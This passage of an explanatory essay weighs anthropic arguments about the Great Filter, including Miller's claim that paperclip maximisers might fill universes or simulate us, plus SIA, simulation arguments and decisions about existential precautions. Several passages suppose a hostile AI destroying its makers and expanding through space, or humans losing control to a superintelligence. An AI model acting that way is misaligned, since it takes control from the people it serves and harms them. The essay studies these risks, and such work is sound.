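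Kipping then assumes that observers like us arise in proportion to the rate of expansions. The number alive today is proportional to that rate multiplied by the share of space still open, and it peaks when expanders have taken 63% of the universe. With Olson's prior, which gives each factor of ten in the rate the same probability, SIA makes every filled share between 0 and 100% equally likely, so the peak does not make 63% the most likely share. Kipping's assumption also amounts to holding *q* fixed, so we can't use the result to estimate how likely a civilisation like ours is to expand.

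Kipping also considers counting every moment of observers' lives over the whole history of the universe. A rough calculation favours universes where expansions begin often, which produce many observers and then fill up quickly. We would then live shortly, on a cosmic timescale, before the space around us fills up. Kipping warns that the calculation is incomplete because it leaves out the lifetimes of stars and civilisations. The calculation also concerns the arrival of another civilisation's machines, which would be the opposite of a filter.

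If expanders spread as quietly as Ivliev suggests, the grabby aliens model still limits how densely they can be distributed, but we can no longer infer from an unaltered sky that they travel fast. If they left living planets alone, they also would not set a deadline for later observers to appear.

### What remains of Miller's argument

Miller assumed that paperclip maximisers close unfiltered universes to new life, and Olson's formula shows how much difference this would make. Take two universes in which human-stage civilisations appear at the same rate *γ*. In one, half of them expand at half the speed of light, and in the other, a filter stops them all. At the present date, the filtered universe has more new civilisations by the following factor.

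| Human-stage civilisations per billion years | Share of the unfiltered universe still open | Advantage of the filtered universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 290 million galaxies | 92% | 1.1 |
| 1 per 29 million galaxies | 45% | 2.2 |
| 1 per 2.9 million galaxies | 0.04% | 2,800 |
| 1 per 290,000 galaxies | almost none | about 10³⁴ |

The advantage grows from negligible when civilisations are rare to overwhelming when they are common, over a range of a few factors of ten in *γ*. The biological uncertainty in *γ* spans a far wider range. Averaging over that uncertainty leaves Olson and Ord's division by *q*, so their result supports Miller's view that SIA favours universes in which few civilisations expand.

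The table compares civilisations that appear at our date, whereas Miller counted all those that ever arise. Many of the extra civilisations in a filtered universe appear billions of years from now, after expanders would have filled an unfiltered one, so we cannot be among them. If expanders control 40 to 50% of an unfiltered universe today, as Hanson and colleagues estimate, a filter would at most double the number of civilisations appearing now. With one filtered universe for every 999 unfiltered ones, the odds against living under a filter would still be about 500 to 1.

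None of these models shows that a destructive filter is near. In them, *q* is a single number that doesn't distinguish destruction from staying at home. They also can't date a disaster, because their timescales are millions or billions of years. Hanson and colleagues allow a civilisation about ten million years to start expanding, and their results are the same whether one that fails to expand dies within a century or survives for all of that time.

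## Which observers count: simulations, other universes and reference classes

The arguments from counting observers assume that people with experiences like ours live only on young planets, before anyone there has expanded. But a civilisation that had taken over millions of galaxies could run detailed computer simulations of early civilisations. The simulated people might believe, as we do, that they live on a young planet and see no sign of other civilisations. If there were enough of them, most observers like us would exist because a civilisation had expanded, rather than because of a filter.

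### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument says that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it can run large numbers of such simulations.
2. Civilisations that can run them almost never do.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

If the first two are false, simulated people vastly outnumber the originals, and we have no obvious way to tell which we are. A simulation would also explain why we see no aliens. Ćirković notes that they might lie outside its scope, just as models of the Sun's interior leave out other stars.

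Critics object that the argument is circular. Our evidence about what computers can do comes from the world around us, and if that world is simulated, we may be unable to infer anything from it about the simulators' world. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) replies with a version that starts from the general rule that simpler things are more numerous than complex ones. It defines a simulation as something that produces the same observations with less computation. This version doesn't rely on trends in computing on Earth or on the simulators being our descendants, so they could be entirely non-human.

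### Why simulations could cancel Grace's argument

SIA makes a late filter more likely because a late filter allows many civilisations to reach our stage. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which Mark Xu wrote from interviews with Carl Shulman, replies that expanding civilisations could simulate far more people who only seem to be at our stage. In Grace's scenario, young civilisations are common and a filter stops them all. Suppose that, in each galaxy, an expanding civilisation simulates a trillion times as many people at our apparent stage as would live there in Grace's scenario. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over her scenario by a trillion to one, other things being equal.

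Even if you think there is only one chance in a million that anyone could and would run so many conscious simulations, the odds are still a million to one in favor of simulation. Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA, and prefer an approach closer to Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which turns questions about anthropic probability into questions about what to do. They argue that anyone who lets a count of observers overrule other evidence about the filter should, to be consistent, let it do the same for simulations.

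The number of simulated people is highest when expanders control nearly all the resources they could reach. A single expansion in each region is roughly enough for that, because machines spread quickly compared with the time civilisations take to arise. SIA therefore favours a value of *p* × *q* high enough for expanders to fill space, but beyond that it favours a hard past with an easy future about as much as an easier past with a harder future.

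Olson and Ord's formula shows how the effect of SIA on *q* disappears. Without simulations, SIA divides the prior for each value of *q* by *q*. Now suppose that each expanding civilisation simulates *K* civilisations like its own younger self. For every unsimulated civilisation at our stage there are *K* × *q* simulated ones, so SIA multiplies the prior by

(1/*q*) × (1 + *Kq*) = 1/*q* + *K*.

When *K* is large, it swamps 1/*q*, and every value of *q* gets nearly the same weight.

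| Civilisations that each expander simulates (*K*) | SIA's odds for *q* = 0.001 over *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 to 1 |
| 100 | 11 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | about even |

SIA still favours a late filter that lets through fewer than one civilisation in *K*, because there are then too few expanders for simulated civilisations to outnumber unsimulated ones.

Cook's model of expanding civilisations gives a similar result. Cook considered civilisations that simulate their own past and others that simulate a representative sample of young civilisations, using either a fixed amount or a fixed share of their resources. Cook concluded that SIA no longer implies doom when simulations are included. Including them hardly changed the chance that we are alone in the observable universe, which stayed very low under SIA and high under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA).

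All the civilisations in Cook's model have the same chance of expanding. If that chance could vary between civilisations, Cook expects that SIA would favour an unusually high chance for ours, because civilisations that expand would be the ones simulating their own past.

None of this means that our own world will expand. A commenter on Xu and Shulman's post pointed out that if we live outside a simulation, we can't be any of the simulated people, so we shouldn't count them. That brings back the 500 to 1 in the top row. If we live inside a simulation, our future depends on whoever runs it. Simulating a civilisation that has spread across a galaxy would take far more computing power than simulating one young planet, so most simulations would probably stop before their inhabitants got that far. SIA would then give us reason to expect that we won't expand, whether or not we are simulated, but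 we couldn't infer from a simulation being switched off how often unsimulated civilisations fail.

Another rule, Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), stops favouring extra simulations once you almost certainly have an exact copy. Xu and Shulman call FNC self-undermining, because it works only if nobody has duplicates but predicts that we have many.

SSA can also suggest that we are simulated, if simulations are common enough in the universe that actually exists. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers whether advanced civilisations lie dormant until the universe cools and computing takes less energy. Most observers would then live in the far future. According to the paper, we may be more likely under both SIA and SSA to be part of a history simulation run in that era than the one original population.

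### Miller changes his mind

Miller's unfiltered universes contain few observers like us only if the paperclip maximisers that fill them never simulate anyone. Alexey Turchin raised this in the discussion under *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, where Miller had described his three kinds of universe. Miller replied that such machines would "have no need to simulate us", because they would have solved science and would almost certainly not use biology. Turchin answered that each AI would want to know what other AIs exist and what goals they probably have, which would take at least several million simulations, and Miller agreed.

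That concession is enough to overturn the earlier result. In the example with 10,000 universes, the single filtered universe had a million civilisations and the 999 unfiltered ones had 9,990 between them. If a maximiser in each unfiltered universe simulates a thousand civilisations, the chance that we live under a filter drops from 99% to about 50%. If each simulates a million, it drops to 0.1%.

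These figures assume that each simulation contains a whole civilisation. Turchin suggested that an AI might model only a small part of history, perhaps little more than the members of LessWrong. Suppose each simulation contains conscious versions of only 10,000 people out of ten billion, chosen for their influence on AI. A million simulations would then add ten billion observers to each unfiltered universe, equal to the population of one civilisation. An observer picked at random would still have a 99% chance of living under a filter, but someone who knew they were one of the influential 10,000 would have only a 0.1% chance, because every simulation would include such people.

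By 2025, when Miller and Turchin published *Our Reality*, Miller had reversed the premise of his earlier argument. He now thought that paperclip maximisers were probably simulating most observers like us, including us.

The post argues that civilisations like ours often build paperclip maximisers, and that these machines will try to work out which rivals they may meet as they expand. Evolved minds vary much less than possible AIs do, so a maximiser could simulate many evolved species and record what each one builds. It would focus on civilisations that arose early, since their machines would have claimed the most space, and it would have little reason to simulate a planet where aliens prevented anyone from building an AI. If we are in such a simulation, this would explain why we exist early in the universe's history and why we see no sign of aliens.

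*Our Reality* predicts that the simulation will end or restart once humans either lose control to a superintelligence or make sure they never build one. Miller therefore still has a reason to think we live near an end, but the cause is no longer a filter. The machine running the simulation would have passed the whole Great Filter.

Two months later, Miller and Turchin addressed the supposed simulator directly in *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*. They gave it reasons to keep simulating humanity, such as our ability to notice its blind spots, but admitted that their confidence in the theory was "less than total".

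### Would a paperclip maximiser need conscious people?

Several readers of *Our Reality* doubted that anyone would learn about rival AIs this way. One pointed out that engineers don't simulate aircraft molecule by molecule. A maximiser could run far more simulations if it left out details such as butterflies, and perhaps conscious beings too. Another reader replied that a simulation needs only enough detail to fool the people in it, so most of the computing would go into their brains. That reduces the computing each simulation needs, but it doesn't show that predicting what people will build requires simulating conscious people. Miller and Turchin list this among the ways they could be wrong, along with the possibility that an AI could estimate the range of its rivals without any simulation.

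Our physics also seems more elaborate than a simulation would need. If a simulator can run a far greater number of crude worlds than detailed ones, we should expect to live in about the crudest world that can contain conscious beings and still pass for real. Defenders of the simulation hypothesis answered that the simulator could fill in fine detail only when somebody looks through a microscope, so we may never see most of it.

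Other readers accepted the simulation scenario but questioned who would be running it. An AI that shared its makers' values would also have reason to learn about rivals. One reader suggested that the simulators could be a civilisation trying to solve philosophy by watching how others approach it. If simulators like these are responsible, most observers like us could still live in simulations, but our situation would not be evidence that civilisations usually lose control of their AI.

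The post also concedes that if intelligent life is rare enough, the expansion of the universe may keep a maximiser from ever meeting a rival, in which case it would have no reason to study any. The uncertainty about *p* therefore affects this argument too, since a maximiser has most to gain from simulations where civilisations are common.

### Who belongs in the reference class

How simulations affect SSA's answer depends on the reference class. Suppose only one universe exists, and it is equally likely to be either of two kinds. Both kinds have a thousand civilisations at our stage, with ten billion people each. In one kind, a late filter stops all of them. In the other, one civilisation expands until it has 10¹⁹ members, the number Ćirković gives as an example for a civilisation using a whole galaxy's resources. In the last column of the table, this civilisation also simulates 10¹⁵ people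 who think they live at our stage.

| Rule and reference class | Chance of a late filter, no simulations | Chance of a late filter, with simulations |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, only people who seem to be at our stage | 50% | 50% |
| SSA, everyone | 99.9999% | 99.99% |
| SIA | 50% | 1% |

If you count everyone, SSA makes a late filter nearly certain, because only about one person in a million in the expanding universe would live at our stage. Simulations weaken this effect but come nowhere near cancelling it. Under SIA, they make expansion the likely answer. (Without them, SIA gives 50% here because both universes have the same number of civilisations at our stage. In Grace's argument, a late filter comes with more of them.)

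If the members of the expanding civilisation are machines, the second row applies when your reference class includes them, and the first when it doesn't. The first row also applies if you count only people who wonder whether a filter lies ahead, as long as members of an expanding civilisation no longer wonder about it.

The wide class creates another difficulty. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum argues that if the universe is infinite and contains civilisations of every size, we should expect to belong to a very large one, yet we belong to a small one. With the populations used above, people in large civilisations outnumber the rest by about ten million to one even if 99% of civilisations are small. For the rarity of large civilisations to remove the conflict, fewer than about one in a billion civilisations could ever become large, which would require a severe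 late filter.

To resolve the conflict, Olum also considers whether galactic colonisation is impossible for a reason we don't know, or whether we are a lost colony of a large civilisation and have forgotten it. The second explanation works only if large civilisations often split into isolated groups, but those that stayed united would grow faster and contain most of the people. Ćirković says Olum's reasoning has several systematic deficiencies. The conflict also disappears if members of galactic civilisations don't belong in our reference class.

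Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue that the ordinary doomsday argument fails in an infinite universe, where there are many short-lived and many long-lived civilisations. They replace it with a "universal doomsday" argument, which concerns civilisations in general rather than ours alone and takes our early position as evidence that most of them are short-lived.

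Suppose that long-lived civilisations have a thousand times as many people as short-lived ones. You give equal probability to a theory on which half of all civilisations are long-lived and a theory on which one in a million is. Under SSA with a reference class that includes everyone, being born as early as we were is about 500 times more likely on the pessimistic theory. The probability of that theory rises from 50% to 99.8%, and the chance that our own civilisation is long-lived falls from 25% to 0.1%.

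*The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) argues that the original calculation should compare theories about how common short-lived civilisations are, as the example does, instead of updating that frequency directly. It accepts the conclusion of the corrected argument. But the conclusion applies only to civilisations similar enough to ours to share our reference class, and *Universal Doomsday* (2013) shows that SIA cancels the shift completely.

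Researchers have not agreed on one reference class, or even on whether to use just one. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the widest class sets such huge odds against any long future that it would make the search for extraterrestrial intelligence "difficult to futile". But we can't simply give up the idea that we are typical of some group. In a large enough cosmos, somebody will make our observations whichever theory is true, so without some assumption about which observers we are likely to be, those observations could not help us choose between theories.

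### Counting without end

Miller's argument needs a further assumption if there are infinitely many universes. Suppose infinitely many have a filter and infinitely many do not. You could list them in groups of one filtered universe and 999 unfiltered ones and conclude that one in a thousand has a filter, or alternate filtered and unfiltered universes and conclude that half do. Both lists include every universe exactly once. Miller and Turchin acknowledge the same problem for their simulation theory, since an infinite universe might contain infinitely many copies of us inside simulations and infinitely many outside.

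A single infinite universe poses fewer problems if it looks much the same everywhere on large scales. You can count civilisations within a sphere and expand the sphere until the proportions stop changing much. Cook counts within a large finite volume for this reason. The arguments of Grace and of Olson and Ord can use the same method, because they compare how densely civilisations fill space. The method may not work for Miller's comparison of universes with different laws, because those universes need not share any space in which to draw the sphere.

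Physicists face this difficulty in the theory of eternal inflation. Inflation is a burst of extremely fast expansion early in a universe's history. In many versions of the theory, it never stops everywhere, and "pocket universes" like ours keep forming wherever it ends. Anything that can happen then happens infinitely often. To compare two outcomes, physicists must choose a measure, a rule for cutting off the infinite counts, and different rules give different ratios. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) warns that many of the simple rules make disastrous predictions. Under some of them, observers who form by random fluctuation vastly outnumber observers with an ordinary evolutionary history.

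One of these rules would explain why we see no aliens, even if there is no filter. Alan Guth, a founder of the theory of inflation, describes it in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. If you count the pocket universes that exist at one moment, young ones hugely outnumber slightly older ones, because inflating space grows so fast and produces more of them as it grows. Most civilisations like ours would therefore live in pockets that had only just had time to produce them. A civilisation even one second more advanced than ours would need a pocket one second older, so it is extraordinarily unlikely that our pocket contains one. Guth says this might explain why searches for alien signals have failed, but he finds it more plausible that the counting rule is wrong.

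The same rule would remove the advantage of Miller's filtered universes, because it gives almost no weight to civilisations that arise after the first ones in each pocket.

The temperature of the background radiation is good evidence against this rule. Pocket universes cool as they age, so a bias towards young ones is also a bias towards hot ones. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) reports that, under the rule, the chance of observing background radiation as cool as 2.75 degrees above absolute zero, roughly what we measure, would be about one in 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶. The paper concludes that eternal inflation predicts nothing until someone supplies a measure, not that the theory is false. The problem can arise even in a finite universe.

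*Hierarchies from Landscape Probability Gradients and Critical Boundaries* (2023) uses a rule that starts a separate clock for each kind of pocket universe when the number of that kind begins to grow at a steady rate. Older pockets reach that point later, and giving them the extra time exactly cancels the bias towards young ones. Civilisations that arise late then count again, so a universe where a filter keeps planets free could regain its advantage. But the rule doesn't determine how common such universes are, which still depends on which laws of physics the pockets have and how often each kind forms.

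## What a filter ahead would mean for risk estimates and choices

A filter ahead and a hostile expanding AI can't both destroy us, so Miller suggested that convincing evidence for both might be better news than convincing evidence for one. He built models in which people receive evidence of two perils but know they face at most one. Whether this should comfort us depends on where the warnings come from.

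### Two warnings that can't both be right

Suppose three possibilities are equally likely: a filter will destroy us before we build advanced AI, a hostile AI will destroy us and then expand, or we are safe. Each danger has its own warning sign, which is ten times more likely if that danger is real than if it isn't. The signs are otherwise independent.

If we see only the sign for AI, the odds of AI, filter and safety are about 10:1:1, and our chance of being safe is one in 12. If we also see the sign for a filter, the odds become 10:10:1 and our chance of being safe falls to one in 21.

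Suppose that both signs come from a single forecasting method, which is equally likely to be perfect or worthless. A perfect method gives a sign only when the corresponding danger is real, while a worthless one gives each sign at random half the time. A perfect method could never give both signs, so if we see both, we know the method is worthless and our risk estimates return to what they were before we saw either sign.

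| Signs seen | Chance of safety, independent signs | Chance of safety, one doubtful method |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 33% | 33% |
| One | 8% | 14% |
| Both | 5% | 33% |

This works even if the method is imperfect. If a sound method also gave a false alarm one time in ten, the chance of safety would still rise from 20% after one sign to 27% after both.

The real warnings about a filter come mostly from astronomy and from counting observers, while those about AI come mostly from how people build AI systems and how the systems behave. That is closer to the independent case, where Miller's conclusion fails. But the warnings could share a flaw. *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* suggests that arguments about the largest questions involve so many unknowns that they tend to drift towards religious prophecy or cosmic horror. Someone who believes both warnings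 mainly because they find such stories gripping should doubt both.

In *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Turchin and Yampolskiy summarise Miller's reasoning differently, as the familiar argument that if hostile AI is a serious risk, the empty sky is evidence for an early filter. On this reading, strong evidence of that risk is a reason to worry less about a late filter, but not to worry less about AI.

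### Precautions that others would have tried

Hanson thought that the more of the filter lies ahead, the more careful humanity should be. But if many civilisations have reached our stage and none has expanded, some of them were probably careful too.

Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*, argue that older civilisations are most likely to have tried the precautions that are cheap, have few side effects and look likely to succeed. If a filter lies ahead, those precautions failed, so we should trust them less than we otherwise would. They would look for knowledge that earlier civilisations couldn't have had. For example, perhaps nobody could have detected dark energy a billion years ago, because the universe hadn't yet expanded enough. If so, we should put extra effort into finding out whether that discovery offers a way past the filter.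 They would also have astronomers search for planets destroyed by physics experiments, since one of those might reveal the filter.

They also say that the silent sky should make us at least slightly more willing to attempt a self-improving AI. A failed attempt could produce a paperclip maximiser, and we see none, so perhaps few civilisations have tried this way of escaping the filter.

That reasoning holds only if a late filter is fairly likely. Suppose that rushing to build AI gives us a 50% chance of survival wherever the filter is. If we don't rush, we have a 90% chance when the filter is behind us and almost none when it is ahead. Rushing is the better choice only if the chance of a late filter is above 44%. The example also assumes that rushing can't itself be the filter, for instance by starting a war that leaves no working machines.

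Miller has proposed another experiment: broadcasting as loudly as possible for a month and watching for anything strange. He considers aliens less likely to destroy us over the next few centuries than bioterrorism or runaway AI. The blogger who reported the idea thought that there were too many unknowns and that the experiment might harm our distant descendants. By Miller and Felton's reasoning, a month of radio signals also takes so little effort that many other civilizations should have tried it.

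In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Carl Shulman extends the problem with a story from the philosophers Gibbard and Harper. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to find him. Similarly, if almost every civilisation at our stage fails, then almost none adopts a precaution that works, so the fact that we have adopted one is strong evidence that it won't save us.

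We can put rough numbers on this using the same reasoning as Hanson's bound. Suppose a million civilisations have reached our stage and none has expanded. Then the number that adopted a given precaution, multiplied by that precaution's chance of success, can't be much more than one.

| Share of civilisations that adopt the precaution | Highest likely chance that it works |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
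| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | no limit |

Shulman allows that a precaution might work if a bizarre fluke made it possible for us. A common feature, such as knowing about the Great Filter, would not be enough. A precaution might also improve our chances but leave us almost certain to fail.

Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that a world government could try to escape the filter by using a quantum random-number generator to decide which technologies to give up, such as nanotechnology, high-energy physics or synthetic biology. If 100 civilisations have failed before us, the government would make about seven random yes-or-no choices, which gives 128 possible paths. If only one of those is safe, our chance of survival is about 1%. They note that if every civilisation chose at random like this, the random choices could themselves explain why all of them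 died. They therefore propose tossing a coin first to decide whether to use the random method at all.

A commenter on their draft, Vladimir Slepnev, compared our position to that of a student who must guess which fruit the examiner has in mind. If an equally clever student has already failed, the obvious answer, "apple", is probably wrong, and it's better to choose a less obvious one than to pick at random. But civilisations don't know how many others went before them, and if they all assume the same number, they will all choose the same answer.

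Random choice is a poor plan unless you are nearly sure that a destructive filter lies ahead. If you think the chance is one in ten, the plan adds at most about 0.1 percentage points to our chance of survival, and nine times out of ten we give up useful technologies without any benefit. Turchin and Yampolskiy call it a last resort, and say it makes sense only if we are sure that other explanations of the empty sky are false.

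### A filter must have a cause

Stuart Armstrong wrote *The Great Filter isn't magic either* after hearing Miller speak. His main point is that if civilisations destroy themselves, something specific must destroy them, and we can look for evidence about it. The empty sky rules out the theory that there is no filter but, leaving aside any argument from counting observers, doesn't change the odds between an early filter and a late one. Evidence about the causes does change those odds. Even if they were a million to one in favour of a late filter, evidence that halved them twenty times would make them about even.

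Suppose that nuclear war is the filter, that only one civilisation in 10²⁰ gets through its first two centuries with nuclear weapons, and that the danger is the same every year. The chance of a fatal war would then be about 21% a year, and our chance of surviving the 77 years since a second country tested a bomb would have been about one in 50 million. Our survival is therefore very strong evidence against this version of the hypothesis, though it provides little evidence about a danger that appears only late in the period.

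Nobody can look back on a war that killed everyone, so every surviving civilisation has a past without one, however dangerous that past was. Some writers call these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow" and think they bias our estimates of risk. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that they don't. If he is right, Armstrong can count the years without a nuclear war as ordinary evidence.

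Armstrong also answers the worry that other civilisations have already tried everything. He asks whether people who take the Great Filter seriously are ever likely to run the world. If that is unlikely, we can't assume that most other civilisations put such people in charge. Ideally, we would persuade powerful people and find it very hard to do. Success would be some evidence that it wasn't so hard, but achieving anything that would be unlikely under a late filter also makes a late filter less likely.

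This is a good reply to complete fatalism, but it doesn't remove Shulman's limit. If one civilisation in a thousand puts such people in charge, their chance of success under the table's assumptions is still at most about one in a thousand. Armstrong's more hopeful point is that unusual progress gives us a reason to think the table never described our situation.

Armstrong advises that if we fear a late filter, we should suspect the dangers we understand least. Suppose current estimates put the overall risk of nuclear war at 10%. Paper A shows that these estimates left out many important facts and lowers the figure to 5%. Paper B uses excellent data and several lines of evidence to raise it to 20%. Paper B makes nuclear war more likely but less plausible as the Great Filter, because a filter needs a risk of something like 99.99%, and a well-supported estimate of 20% makes so high a risk unlikely.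 Paper A lowers the estimate but shows how wrong such estimates can be, so the new one may be wrong too. Armstrong gives biotechnology as an example of a poorly understood danger, whereas asteroid risks are well enough understood that a late filter would hardly change our estimate of them.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, explains why biotechnology could be a filter ahead. Until now only a few people have had the power to end civilisation, but biotechnology may give it to thousands or millions. Sotos models how long civilisations last using one number for how lethal their biotechnology is and another for their psychology and society.

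A simpler calculation shows how sensitive such a forecast can be to the number of people with that power. Suppose each of them has a one in a million chance of using it in any year, independently of the others. With a thousand such people, the risk over 50 years is about 5%. With a million, the chance of surviving 50 years is about one in 10²², which is the size of the whole Great Filter. Nobody knows how many people will have this power or how good the defences will be, so a moderate estimate of the risk could be very wrong.

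### Which dangers move up the list

Grace's argument implies that an AI that expands is a smaller risk than other dangers. The argument favours worlds where many civilisations have reached our stage, and almost none of them can have released such an AI.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that the filter is early and we are the only civilisation at our stage, in which case we face a 20% risk from a hostile expanding AI and a 5% risk from everything else. In the remaining 1% case, 10,000 civilisations have reached our stage and something other than an expanding AI destroys practically all of them. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) multiplies the odds of this second case by 10,000.

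| Danger | Before counting observers | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile expanding AI | 20% | 0.2% |
| Anything else that destroys us | 6% | 99% |

If the filter were a barrier to travel instead, the AI risk would fall just as far, but the other risk wouldn't rise.

The table doesn't show what the other danger is. A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that a late filter implies an unidentified risk much more likely than a runaway AI. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't particularly expect a bigger threat. He thought it possible that an older species' AI lets civilisations get as far as ours but no further, though he wasn't sure what we should do about that.

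Turchin and Yampolskiy give a general reason to worry about dangers nobody has thought of. If a thousand possible disasters have the same small probability, and evidence then makes one of them a hundred times more likely, the other 999 together are still about ten times as likely as the one we are watching.

Miller's argument about universes with unusual laws is a reason to look for the filter in physics, since a filter in those laws would affect every species. If the filter is a trap rather than a barrier to travel, high-energy experiments are an obvious place to look. Bostrom has discussed one possibility, in which a particle collider creates a strange form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself.

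Working on the most likely danger doesn't always do the most good. In the example above, a programme that cut the AI risk from 20% to 18% would help only if the filter is early, which has a probability of about 1% under SIA, so it would improve our chances by about 0.02 percentage points. A common precaution against the late filter could have at most about a one in 10,000 chance of working, because 10,000 civilisations have failed, so it would improve our chances by at most about 0.01 points. Even someone who accepts Grace's argument could therefore reasonably work on AI first. The comparison would change if we found a precaution that hardly any other civilisations could have tried, or if we cared about delaying a disaster as well as avoiding it.

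### Choosing for everyone in our position

These calculations depend on whether we accept SIA. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) offers a way to choose without settling that question. You assign each possible world the probability an outsider would give it, assume that everyone in exactly your position will make the same choice as you, and ask which choice has the best results overall.

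His main example is Sleeping Beauty. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and then puts her to sleep on Sunday without telling her the result. If the coin landed heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it landed tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay?

If she adds up the gains of both awakenings, a price of *x* gives her an expected total of

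½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should pay up to two thirds of a pound. That is how someone who accepted SIA would bet. If she treats the awakenings as different people and cares about their average gain, the expected result is ½ − *x*, and she should pay no more than 50p. Someone who accepted the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) would bet that way. The chance of tails is one half in both calculations, and only her values differ.

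People in similar situations are rarely exact copies, but under Armstrong's theory they can treat their decisions as linked if believing in the link makes it true. This happens, for example, when two people each believe they will make the same choice and that belief leads them to do so.

Under the theory, the odds a presumptuous philosopher will accept depend on what the philosopher values. One who adds up everyone's welfare will bet at enormous odds on the universe with more observers, because if that universe is real, a vast number of other philosophers win the same bet. One who cares only about personal winnings will want even odds.

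Armstrong treats the doomsday argument similarly. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a long future, in which a thousand times as many people will have lived as in a short one. You can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if the future is long and one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. If you care about average welfare, the coin coupon is worth about 500 times as much to you, because it may pay when there are few people and each pound raises the average more. Choosing it looks like betting on doom, but you still give doom a probability of one half.

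Wei Dai applied this kind of reasoning to the filter in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, a LessWrong post replying to Hanson and Bostrom. If you had to choose whether a coin toss that might destroy humanity happened now or in five years, you would choose the later date because everyone would get five more years. By the same logic, a universe with a late filter contains more life than one with an early filter, so Dai asked why anyone should call a late filter bad news. Hanson answered that we already know we have passed the early filters, so learning that the biggest ones lie ahead is discouraging.

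They agreed more about what to do. Precautions against a late filter waste resources if the filter was early, but more civilisations like ours exist in universes where it is late. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a late filter exists and a thousand civilisations face it, and that otherwise ours is the only civilisation. A precaution reduces each civilisation's welfare by one unit and helps only against the late filter, perhaps by delaying the disaster for a generation. Someone who wants the highest total welfare should take the precaution if it benefits each civilisation facing the filter by more than about two units, while someone who wants the highest average should take it only if that benefit is more than a thousand units.

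The number of civilisations matters less if the benefit is expansion. Since none has expanded, we should expect a precaution that all thousand adopt to produce only about one expansion in total. A civilisation with no filter ahead could produce one by itself. Someone who cares mainly about the enormous populations that expansion would allow therefore has no special reason to focus on worlds with late filters.

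Paul Almond, another commenter on Turchin and Yampolskiy's draft, suggested a more unusual use of linked decisions. We could adopt a policy of never becoming visible to other civilisations. If everyone at our stage reasons as we do, they will have adopted it too, which would explain the empty sky without any civilisation having died out. But nearly every civilisation would have to follow the same reasoning and keep to the policy for ever, which is as hard to believe as the idea that they all prefer not to expand into space.

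### Acting as if we are not simulated

If most people with our experiences live in simulations, a policy for everyone in our position applies mostly to simulated people. But the few who aren't simulated may have far more influence. Suppose there are 999 simulated civilisations for each original, with ten billion people in each, so that the simulations contain about 10¹³ people. If the original civilisation could grow to 10¹⁹ members, a choice that raised its chance of doing so by one percentage point would add 10¹⁷ people on average, or 10,000 times as many as live in all the simulations.

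Someone who wants to do the most good for the most people should therefore act largely as if we are not simulated, even while believing we probably are. So Grace's argument applies again for anyone who reasons with SIA.

The case is weaker for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since 999 out of every 1,000 of them would be simulated. The greatest danger to the simulated people might be that somebody switches the simulation off. Miller and Turchin's appeal to the supposed simulator is meant to prevent that, but we don't know whether anyone is there to read it or what would persuade them.
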